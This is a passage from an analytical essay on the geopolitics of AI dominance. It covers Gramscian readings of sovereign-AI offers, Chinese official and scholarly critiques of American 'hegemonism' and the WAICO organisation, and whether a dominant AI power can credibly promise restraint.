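The closest published match to *trasformismo* is an argument about sovereign AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports Grohmann and Costa Barbosa's argument that large technology companies co-opt the idea of sovereignty by selling it as a service. It also cites Jang's warning that such offers let governments and companies advertise independence while the country still depends on American firms. OpenAI, for example, offers to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Cox thought the idea of self-reliance had been co-opted in a similar way.

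Some demands are harder to absorb this way. The same paper says that South Korea and Taiwan want their own models partly because of how the dominant companies' models answered politically charged questions. A data centre in Seoul does not solve that problem if it runs the same models.

India may be the best example of a country using the offer without accepting the whole arrangement. *Sovereign AI* (2025), which draws on Gramsci to argue that sovereignty includes control over a country's dominant narratives, describes Indian policy as "managed interdependence". India keeps sensitive infrastructure at home and supports its own languages while remaining connected to foreign AI companies. It seems to be choosing carefully what to accept rather than giving up its opposition. A Gramscian could still argue that India has grown comfortable with American dominance, as in Cox's image of the pillow,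 and it is hard to see how India could prove otherwise.

### When consent is real

Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, agree with Cox that hegemony works partly through beliefs, but they take more seriously the possibility that foreign leaders have changed their minds. They describe three ways this can happen. A dominant state may persuade foreign elites through diplomacy, exchanges and study abroad, so that their beliefs change before their policies do. It may use rewards and threats to change their policies first, and the elites then come to believe in those policies. Or it may rebuild another country's institutions, as the United States did in occupied Germany and Japan.

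They expected real changes of belief to come mainly after wars or political crises, to depend on elites more than the public, and usually to follow the use of material power. So even if the UAE's leaders joined for the chips, they may later come to share some American ideas about AI. Their initial self-interest does not prove that their consent will stay shallow.

Real belief is hard to tell from mere compliance. Ikenberry and Kupchan cite the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between people who comply because they see no realistic alternative and people who accept the ruler's moral claims. Both groups may behave identically. The difference is easiest to see when the leader weakens, because those who complied out of necessity then have less reason to continue. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not be weakening, so nobody could easily run this check, and its leaders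 might mistake obedience for approval for decades.

Sincere agreement does not make domination benign either. Ikenberry and Kupchan compare British India, where liberal ideas took root among the elite and made British rule easier, with Egypt, where Britain relied more on coercion and its hold was more fragile. Few people now think that Indian acceptance justified the empire. Indians also used these ideas against British rule. In *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901), the nationalist Dadabhai Naoroji criticized Britain's conduct by appealing to its professed principles. Talk of "democratic AI" could similarly let foreign critics judge American companies by a standard the companies chose themselves.

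### What would count against the theory?

A Gramscian account can accommodate every outcome, so it doesn't explain any of them. If a government buys American AI, a Gramscian can say that it has consented, and if it builds its own, that it is resisting. Any gain from the deal can be called a concession, and any quarrel between the companies and Washington an internal contradiction of the bloc. People who use the theory need to say what evidence would count against it.

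Cox expected hegemonic rules to be flexible. He argued that international institutions grant exceptions and that members revise the rules when circumstances change, so a small amendment is not evidence against his theory. It would count against the theory if weaker partners changed a rule that mattered to the leader despite its objections, if they could leave without heavy losses, or if they could make the leader keep a promise it wanted to break.

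The postwar order's record on all three is mixed. Developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly in 1974 to call for a New International Economic Order, and the rich countries mostly ignored it. But France left NATO's military command in 1966, made American troops go home, and suffered little for it. In December 2003 President Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and Europe threatened to retaliate. That was a real limit on the leader, but it did not last. The United States later blocked new appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

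So far, American AI offers do poorly on two of these tests. Partner governments can adapt ChatGPT to their own culture, but neither OpenAI for Countries nor the export programme gives them a way to change the basic terms or enforce a promise against Washington. The Commerce Department did not approve a large sale of Nvidia's best chips to the UAE's G42 until November 2025, six months after the announcement.

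Partners can leave more easily. Abu Dhabi has not relied on OpenAI alone, and in September 2025 a university there and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on a Chinese one. A partner would also keep the data centre on its soil if the partnership ended, although replacing the American chips would be difficult. As long as several suppliers offer models of similar quality, the strong Gramscian claim that partners can't imagine an alternative looks wrong. The claim would be more plausible if the American lead grew as large as Anthropic hopes.

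There is little sign that the rhetoric has persuaded people abroad. In Pew's 2025 survey, more people trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States. Governments that signed deals had more concrete reasons, such as chips and investment. The phrase "democratic AI" may work better on Americans. Altman first made his argument in the *Washington Post*, and OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) compared the company's American building plans with China's approval of ten new nuclear reactors. A company that needs electricity, permits and export licences would have reason to present its expansion as a defence of democracy, whatever its leaders believe. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, doubted that the strategy would even be good for business while President Trump was driving away America's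 closest allies.

### China's offers

Chinese offers deserve the same suspicion. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Cooperation for everyone is an even more universal ideal than democracy, so a Gramscian has no reason to trust the Chinese offer more. If members could change the organisation's rules against Beijing's wishes, that would be a good reason to take the offer at face value. But China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea ruling suggests that it would resist being bound on anything important.

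Chinese-built data centres raise the same concerns about dependence as American ones. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China had built and equipped, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China and the African Union denied it.

Open-weight models do much better, because a country can keep a downloaded copy and change it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove Chinese censorship and published the result. But a Chinese company does not have to publish its next model. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, says they have begun to withhold their best models.

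American companies can offer the same exit. The Action Plan encouraged open models, and OpenAI released two in August 2025. But for the most capable systems, Anthropic objects that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. That is a serious safety argument, though keeping the weights private also preserves the supplier's ability to withdraw access.

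## What do Chinese officials and scholars say about American AI dominance?

Chinese officials were condemning American dominance long before AI mattered to either country. They call it hegemonism, the usual English translation of *baquan zhuyi*, which means a strong state's domination of others.

### What hegemonism means

The Chinese word for hegemony comes from *ba*, which in ancient China meant an overlord who led other states by strength rather than virtue. English-speaking scholars can call a country a hegemon just because it leads the international system, but a Chinese official who uses the word is accusing the country of bullying. In Chinese usage, the "benevolent global hegemony" that Kristol and Kagan proposed in 1996 is almost a contradiction in terms.

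"Big-nation hegemony" entered China's official vocabulary in January 1971, according to Joachim Glaubitz, who studied the term's diplomatic use. In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, China and the United States each renounced hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and opposed any other country's attempt to establish it. Both governments had the Soviet Union in mind. Beijing had seen Moscow as a serious threat since it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, according to *The New Balance in Asia*.

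Deng (1974), in *Speech By Chairman of the Delegation of the People's Republic of China*, told the UN General Assembly that both superpowers were seeking world hegemony, and that the Soviet Union was the more vicious. He defined a superpower as an imperialist country that subjects other countries everywhere to aggression, interference, control, subversion or plunder. He promised that China would never become one, and said that if it did, the people of the world should oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. Deng (1984), in *We Must Safeguard World Peace and Ensure Domestic Development*, repeated that China would never seek hegemony, even after it became prosperous and powerful.

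As Small Wars Journal's *Hegemony and the Chinese Grand Strategy* (2026) points out, the Communist Party uses "hegemony" to describe how a state uses its power, regardless of how much it has. A China that led the world in AI could therefore deny being hegemonic for as long as its own leaders approved of its conduct. Americans who call their country's dominance benevolent are just as free to judge their own conduct.

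### The 2023 paper

In February 2023, China's foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (Xinhua, 2023), a long paper on American political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. The paper accused the United States of using or discarding international law as it saw fit, and of imposing self-serving rules in the name of a "rules-based international order". It listed agreements and bodies that Washington had left, including UNESCO, the Paris Agreement and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It also accused Washington of dividing the world with a false narrative of "democracy versus authoritarianism".

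The section on technology, which China Daily also printed, begins with intellectual property. The ministry said that the United States had forced its own standards on the world through the 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, and that American companies profited from the resulting monopoly. It also said that in the 1980s the United States threatened Japan with a finding of unfair trade, imposed retaliatory tariffs and made it sign a semiconductor agreement. According to the ministry, Japan's share of the chip market then fell from 50 percent to 10 percent.

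The ministry complained mainly about the treatment of Chinese companies. Washington had cut the telecoms company Huawei off from chips and operating systems, put more than 1,000 Chinese firms on sanctions lists, and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their exports. The ministry said Washington had also put "democracy" and "human rights" labels on technology to justify a blockade by a small group of allies. The section ends by describing American spying, including on Chancellor Merkel.

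The ministry mentioned AI only once, in a list of technologies under American controls, so officials later applied an existing argument to AI. Stella Chen's *Digital Hegemony* traces that argument in the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, to January 2015, when an article about a European investigation of Google warned Europeans that they could become "slaves" under American digital hegemony. The newspaper used the term "digital hegemony" more harshly after Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019.

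### China's proposals for AI

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The initiative called for respect for national sovereignty. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, "technological monopolies", and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. These objections were clearly aimed at the United States, although the initiative did not name it.

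In July 2025 the government followed this with an action plan. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The label is politically useful because it makes a country that withholds AI seem to be keeping something that belongs to everyone, though most AI is not a public good in the economist's sense. Premier Li Qiang, who proposed a cooperation organisation at the same conference, warned delegates about an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

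Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed at the end of the month. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes AI cooperation and governance. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that a council will make the decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. The first priority is to train people and spread access to AI in developing countries. In August the organisation was still settling its leadership, so nobody could yet tell whether its members could outvote China.

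### What officials said in 2026

On 5 June, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). China is itself a major country, and only the United States has more advanced AI.

Xi made the fullest statement at the Shanghai conference in July, where he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He opposed overstretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. He also warned against creating a "new historical injustice", a phrase that connects AI with colonialism.

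His offers were more modest than his language. Over five years, China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system, and set up cooperation centres with six regional and other groupings. These are useful, but they cost China little and include no share in its most advanced systems.

After Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesperson, responded twice. On 14 September he said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He was less dismissive of the danger the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he mentioned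 safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and a new Chinese framework for classifying its risks. He insisted that no single country or company could find a solution alone and that the UN should be the main channel.

Guo seems to have objected less to caution than to who proposed it and on what terms. Amodei had tied the length of any slowdown to the American lead and called a Chinese advantage a danger to American security. No Chinese official could easily endorse that. But Guo did not say whether China would slow down under fairer terms, which would have been a more useful answer.

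Chinese leaders took a softer tone with President Trump. According to the Chinese account reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi said in Washington in September that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The article does not mention chips, monopoly or hegemony, and it describes the United States and China as "two major countries" building a relationship of strategic stability.

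Governments are usually polite to visiting presidents, so the silence proves little. Still, after telling developing countries in July that governance should rest on the UN and a broad consensus, Xi discussed the dangers with Trump alone in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Because Trump held that view, a bilateral arrangement may have been the most Xi could get.

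### Yan Xuetong on humane authority

Chinese scholars work under censorship, and few could safely publish an argument that their own government is hegemonic. But they disagree with officials and with one another more than official statements suggest.

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known scholars of international relations, agrees with realists that states compete for power, but he also argues that a state's power depends partly on how moral its leadership is. Kallio (2026), in *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*, explains how Yan took this idea from Xunzi, a philosopher of the third century BCE. Xunzi distinguished a true king, who won people over by justice, from an overlord, who gained allies by being trustworthy, and a ruler who relied on intrigue and force. Yan translates these three kinds of rule as humane authority, hegemony and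 tyranny.

Hegemony, as Yan uses the word, is therefore better than what the ministry calls hegemonism. A hegemon keeps its word to its allies and can bring stability, but only to them. Yan thinks both Cold War alliances worked this way. A humane authority obeys international norms more strictly than it expects others to, and offers protection more widely. For example, Yan suggests that nuclear states should reduce their arsenals and give security guarantees to non-nuclear states.

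By this standard, a lead-then-share coalition that protected its members and bargained with everyone else would be a hegemony at best. To count as a humane authority, the United States would have to accept stricter limits on its own AI than it asked of other countries.

Yan wants China to lead with hard power as well as virtue. He calculates a state's total power by multiplying its hard power (military and economic) by its soft power (cultural and political), each scored from 1 to 3. A tyranny with the most hard power and the least soft power scores 3 × 1 = 3, while a humane authority with the same hard power scores 3 × 3 = 9. Good conduct therefore increases a state's power, but a virtuous state with little hard power also scores only 3.

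Yan's result depends on the upper limit of 3, which makes sense if no state can be vastly stronger than the rest. A decisive strategic advantage would exceed that limit. If AI raised a tyranny's hard power to 10, the tyranny would score 10 and overtake the best humane authority. Yan's reason for thinking that bullies lose would then fail, whichever country had the advantage.

Yan also gives his own government uncomfortable advice. In the interview *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, Yan (2016) said that China should build military partnerships, which officials generally reject, cut back on economic aid, and become a more humane society at home. Kallio goes further on this last point. Xunzi linked a ruler's authority abroad to how he governed his own people, and Kallio doubts that a one-party state can attract much willing support. He judges that Communist rule has been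 a benevolent dictatorship at best and totalitarian at worst.

### Scholars on AI and digital power

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes an argument close to the official one. In a definition translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, she says digital hegemony arises when a few countries use their advantages in technology, platforms, data, rules and narratives to dominate the world order. She calls the United States its principal representative. She also argues, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, that the last three American administrations differed in emphasis but all treated China as their most important competitor in AI. If so, Beijing has little reason to expect better terms from a new president.

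Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots, treats American digital power as a model for China. He argues in *China's AI Gambit* that the United States gained "a truly global mechanism of discursive control" by spreading the technical standards of the internet. He wants China to do the same with open-source AI and the standards that come with it. He sees American export restrictions as an opportunity because they leave customers for Chinese companies to serve.

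Cai and Liu describe much the same mechanism, in which a country that spreads its technology gets to shape the rules and its customers find it hard to leave. Cai considers this unjust, while Liu wants China to use it. Liu's essay is awkward for officials who present open models as a gift to the world, although a model that extends Chinese influence can still be free and useful to a hospital in Nairobi.

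Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent AI researcher in Beijing, argues in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that the idea of a race itself helps America. He says the prevailing story about the race makes companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest cautiously, while the world's capital flows to the United States and widens its lead. American technical success seems to explain these effects at least as well. But his argument gives Chinese officials a reason to call AI a "symphony" rather than a contest.

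### Are the accusations accurate?

Many of the Chinese accusations are true, and readers can check them without relying on Beijing. Snowden's documents revealed American spying on allies. The chip controls are public regulations, and Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan spoke openly of keeping a large lead. Washington did withdraw from the agreements on the ministry's list.

The ministry was less reliable about causes. It said the United States "orchestrated" the Arab Spring, but the uprisings surprised American officials, and one of them brought down President Mubarak of Egypt, an American partner for 30 years. It also credited the United States with removing Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, although President Reagan supported Marcos until huge protests and a military revolt had made Marcos's position hopeless.

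The account of Japan's chip industry is partly right. Washington did use tariffs and threats against an ally that depended on American protection. But Japan's share of the market fell to 10 percent over about three decades, and South Korean and Taiwanese companies took much of the business. Japan still makes many of the materials and machines that chip factories need.

The ministry blamed the American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on a desire to build weapons freely, but did not mention that NATO had found Russia in breach of it. China never joined the treaty and had many missiles of the kind it banned.

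The paper obviously served Chinese interests, but that does not make its claims false. The motive is a reason to check the claims rather than take the paper's word for them. If other evidence confirms a claim, it no longer matters who made it. The motive is also a good reason to look for what the paper left out, including whether China does the same things.

### China's own record

Deng's pledge was already hard to reconcile with China's conduct when he made it. Three months earlier, in January 1974, Chinese forces had driven South Vietnamese troops out of the western Paracel Islands. In 1979, after Vietnam overthrew Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government, a Chinese ally, China invaded Vietnam to punish it.

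In September 2015 Xi said beside President Obama that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, where it was building artificial islands on disputed reefs. By 2018 China had put missiles on three of them. Chinese officials called the missiles defensive and pointed to American naval patrols. China also rejected an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea, although it had ratified the treaty that the tribunal applied.

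China has also used trade much as Washington has. When it punished Lithuania in 2021 over the Taiwanese office in Vilnius, it pressed the German car-parts maker Continental to stop using Lithuanian components, Reuters reported. This resembles the American secondary sanctions that drove European companies out of Iran. In October 2025, China announced rare-earth controls, later suspended, that copied the American practice of controlling chips made abroad. It claimed the right to license foreign-made goods if its rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value.

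Chinese hackers have spied on a large scale too. In 2024 American officials said a group they linked to the Chinese state had broken into the networks of several American phone companies and taken call records. China denied the accusation.

China's domestic surveillance is harsher than anything the ministry accused the United States of doing with technology. In Xinjiang, police used a system that combined checkpoint records, phone data and personal information to select people for investigation, and many of them were sent to detention camps. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups there may amount to crimes against humanity. Stella Chen notes that state media blame American digital hegemony for obstructing a connected internet, even though party control has created a largely separate one in China.

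This record badly damages China's claim to offer a principled alternative. But it does not make American promises any safer to rely on, since both powers can be self-serving, as realists would expect. It even lends some support to Chinese officials' argument that nobody should trust any single country with dominant AI.

### What other governments make of it

The 37 countries that signed the WAICO agreement include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, which have their own disputes with Washington, but also Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya, Malaysia and Senegal. No European Union member signed, and neither did India, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Japan or South Korea. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026),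 so many governments attended without joining.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure is somewhat high, since the 37 members have about 40 percent of the world's people, more than two-fifths of whom live in China.

Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei all dispute Chinese claims in the South China Sea, yet they signed. They probably wanted training, cheap technology and a place on the council, and the organisation required little of them at first. They can hardly have signed out of a belief that China never bullies its neighbours. The Philippines, whose boats Chinese ships have rammed, stayed out. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Dutch government treaty database) and then joined the Chinese organisation as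 well.

Specialists outside China disagree about how much the organisation will achieve. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than earlier Chinese ones because these countries cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. But she wants to see a broader range of members. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts Xi's promise to respect every culture. She notes that Taiwan is building a language model to depend less on Chinese data, and that Beijing is unlikely to support it.

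In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and then a Chinese one on helping developing countries use it. Both passed by consensus, and each country co-sponsored the other's, so neither resolution shows support for one side. The United States was more isolated in the February 2026 vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel, which passed by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining it in opposition. American allies voted with China because they wanted the panel, so their votes don't show that they accept China's account of American hegemony.

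Many developing countries do not treat Chinese repression as a reason to keep their distance from China. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the report on Xinjiang. Ten of the 37 countries that later signed the WAICO agreement, including Indonesia, Pakistan and China, voted with the majority. Brazil and Malaysia abstained, and none of the 37 voted for the debate. Some of these governments owe China money and some have abuses of their own to hide, so the vote is weak evidence of what they believe.

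Many of these governments have more direct experience of American technology policy than of Chinese theories about it. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil came under the American chip rule of November 2026 four months after they signed the agreement. Their governments may believe the American explanation about smuggling and still see some merit in China's argument.

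## Can a dominant AI power make a believable promise of restraint?

Liberal scholars argue that a dominant state can make credible promises even to states that fear it, and that it has selfish reasons to do so.

### How a winner binds itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied what the leading states did after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that suddenly gains power through victory can dominate the others, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so a leader that wants willing followers has to convince them that it will do neither.

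Ikenberry argues that a leading state can make its promise of restraint believable by joining institutions that limit its freedom. An alliance with joint planning, or a trade body with rules, makes it harder for the leader to act alone and gives other states a say. The leader gives up some immediate gains, and in return the other states accept arrangements that will favour it for a long time.

He compares the result to a constitution, because both "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election in a well-run democracy is out of office for a few years but keeps its property and its right to stand again, so it has no reason to take up arms. Similarly, countries could tolerate a much stronger partner if they had less to lose from being weaker.

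Ikenberry thinks democracies can make more believable promises of restraint than other states, because foreigners can see how a democracy reaches its decisions and can lobby the people who make them, and because its commitments are harder to reverse. In 1815 the European powers failed to agree on a general security guarantee, mainly because nondemocratic states could not bind themselves. Russia's policy, for instance, depended on Tsar Alexander's eccentric personal views.

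The end of the Cold War is the most relevant case for rivals. Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made it less likely that the West would exploit their weakness. If so, an adversary once let the balance of power move sharply against it partly because it trusted the other side's institutions. But the Soviet Union's failing economy left it few alternatives, and its thousands of nuclear weapons gave it some protection if that trust proved misplaced. Putin later described NATO's expansion as a betrayal of promises the West had made at the time.

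AI could produce a windfall of power much like the ones Ikenberry describes. In his account, the leading state restrains itself because it expects to grow weaker and wants rules that will protect it when it does. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage would expect to stay on top, so it would have little reason to restrain itself in exchange for that protection. Ikenberry also argues that a wider gap in power gives weaker states more reason to accept a bargain, though this doesn't explain why the leading state would keep complying with it.

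He calls his model an ideal type that no real settlement fully matches, and the wartime record fits it only loosely even for 1945.

### Can institutions hold a strong state?

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubted that institutions such as NATO limit a hegemon's power. He thought an institution either serves a strong state by binding weaker ones or is independent of the strong state and fails to bind it. In his view, America's allies stayed calm after 1991 because they already trusted American intentions. If he is right, institutions can express trust among friends but cannot make China's government trust American intentions.

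The argument continued in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters between Robert Jervis, Nau and Schweller. Jervis conceded that an institution will not stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules, but argued that institutions work earlier, by shaping what those leaders want and what tools they have. Within governments, for example, the British, German and American armed forces disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the world wars, so leaders had less reason to use them in the Second World War. Another of his examples is West Germany, which never built nuclear weapons, in large part because NATO met many of its needs for security and status.

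Habits like these take decades to form, but the lead Anthropic proposed in 2026 would last one or two years. Jervis's point about tools is more promising for AI, because a president cannot use a weapon that nobody has built.

Schweller proposed testing whether members break the rules less often over time, as they should if institutions gradually change what states want. The United States does badly on this test. Ikenberry (2019) himself, looking back at his book, wrote of the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. The president later threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally.

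### The commitment problem

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some settlement should usually leave both better off than fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asked why rational governments fight anyway. One reason is that they hide how strong and determined they are. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a certain settlement to fighting, but at least one cannot be relied on to keep it.

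Powell (2006) showed that much the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind the three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon described. Suppose one country has an 80 percent chance of defeating another. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains that both would do better to divide what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 than to fight over it. But if the stronger country will soon be almost certain to win, it will then have every reason to demand nearly everything. The weaker country may therefore prefer to fight now, while it still has some chance, even if neither side lies or misunderstands anything.

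A promise to share AI after winning the race has the same weakness, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the United States would gain 10 today by breaking a promise to another country, but lose 30 through reduced trade, angry allies and a damaged reputation. It keeps the promise because breaking it would leave it 20 worse off. After a decisive lead, it would gain 200 by breaking the promise, because there is far more to take. It would lose only 15, because other countries can no longer do much in response, so breaking the promise would leave it 185 better off.

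| | Gain from breaking the promise | Cost of breaking it | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| After a decisive lead | 200 | 15 | +185 |

The government in this example may have been sincere when it made the promise, and it still has the same values, but its opportunities have changed. A government with no wish to dominate would gain nothing from breaking the promise, so it would keep it even if the penalty were small. But a rival cannot be sure which kind of government it is dealing with.

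### Restraint and its two obstacles

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the fullest attempt to solve this problem for AI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI made that easy. They doubt that a decisive advantage will necessarily be possible, but they worry that an adversary that expected the United States to gain one might start a war to prevent it.

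Their version of restraint is much narrower than the promise in a lead-then-share strategy. It would rule out destroying the Chinese state but still allow bullying China over trade, and it would not give anyone a share of the benefits. Even if every measure they propose worked, Brazil would have no more reason than before to expect cheap medicines.

Defenders of restraint argue that it is good for the United States, since even a war it would probably win against a near-equal would bring terrible losses. They also point out that Washington sometimes shaped its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning.

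Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem, shown in the table above, is that penalties which look large today look small to a state with a decisive lead. The type-shift problem is that intentions may change, either because voters elect a more aggressive president or because the same officials become more aggressive once dominance is within reach. No official has ever held such power, so a cautious rival may assume the worst about how officials would use it.

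### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can promise restraint without meaning it, so scholars of signalling look for actions that would require a state to sacrifice something. Patell and Guest use a scheme that divides these actions into four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
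| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The money spent on mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by behaving as promised | A deposit that it forfeits if it attacks |

Sunk costs and instalment costs work badly here because a state that secretly plans to dominate would accept costs at least as high as a peaceful state would. It has even more to gain from avoiding an early war, since it gets to dominate afterwards. A rival therefore can't infer that a state is sincere from its willingness to bear these costs, as is usually assumed.

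Tying hands can work in principle because the state faces the penalty only if it later breaks its promise. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the promise holds if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. A rival then doesn't need to know whether the government is peaceful or aggressive, since either kind would keep its word. In the invented example, the penalty would have to rise from 15 to 200.

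Embarrassment will not be a large enough penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the country profits. Foreign governments normally punish bad faith by refusing later deals, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need them. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because most leaders would rather lead an admired country than a hated one, but they think it is probably too small.

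Reducible costs avoid some of these difficulties because they do not depend on anyone's outrage. The deposit would still have to be enormous.

### Removing the option to attack

The alternative is to make an attack impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. The United States could ensure that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons. Or it could build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them against another country, even when their operators ask.

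A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would have nothing to fear, whoever became president. But nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to check that the systems it knows about are safe and that the United States has no others. Proving that no secret data centre exists could require very intrusive inspections, and the United States would not want inspectors to learn how its best models work.

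The general abilities of AI systems make restraint harder to guarantee. A system that is good at physics and engineering may help invent a weapon that works without any AI, so a strict guarantee might have to forbid a lot of useful research. AI systems also help build their successors, so a guarantee would need to pass from each generation to the next. But a method for making an AI's principles permanent could just as easily make bad principles permanent, and it might prevent developers from correcting a dangerous mistake.

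### What Washington could do soon

Patell and Guest propose several measures that need no major technical breakthrough and that they hope would together reassure rivals. The easiest is regular diplomacy, which gives rivals some evidence of what American officials want and, through repeated contact, might reveal a change of intentions. But officials could say most of the same things whether or not they meant them.

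A more unusual idea is for companies to write respect for other countries' sovereignty, along the lines of the UN Charter, into their model specifications. These are the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest think this would signal American values even if officials could get around it fairly easily. They also suggest rules for the government's own use of AI that would require an audit whenever someone removes a safeguard and allow only a few people to use the altered model.

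The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two limits on military use suggests that a rival would have reason to doubt rules restricting how a dominant power uses AI. A clause protecting China's sovereignty would probably come under more pressure than those limits did. Even if a model were trained to follow the clause, people with access to its weights could easily undo that training.

Hardware limits could be harder to circumvent. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms on the chips that would restrict what a system can do. The designers think the technology could take several years to develop, and it would not solve the problem of general research ability.

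The institutional proposals target the people and procedures behind a decision to attack. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could open its Special Access Programs, which protect its most secret weapons, to more scrutiny. It can now exempt some of these programs from normal reporting, so that only a few members of Congress learn the details. Patell and Guest would end that exemption for weapons derived from AI. But announcing new rules for such weapons may convince rivals that the weapons are coming.

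They would also give Congress more control over the use of force. Presidents have avoided such control before. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and in 2018 the Trump administration argued that its air strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. Ordinary legal wording might not cover an AI attack. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an attack by software could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

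Congressional oversight of covert action also has a gap. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders, or give no advance notice and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline and wider reporting.

These reforms are sensible, but they rely on presidents to obey Congress. Patell and Guest's paper is dated 23 February 2026. Five days later, the United States attacked Iran without authorisation from Congress. A Chinese official would reasonably doubt that a new consultation law would have more effect than the Constitution.

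### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest label three further mechanisms speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

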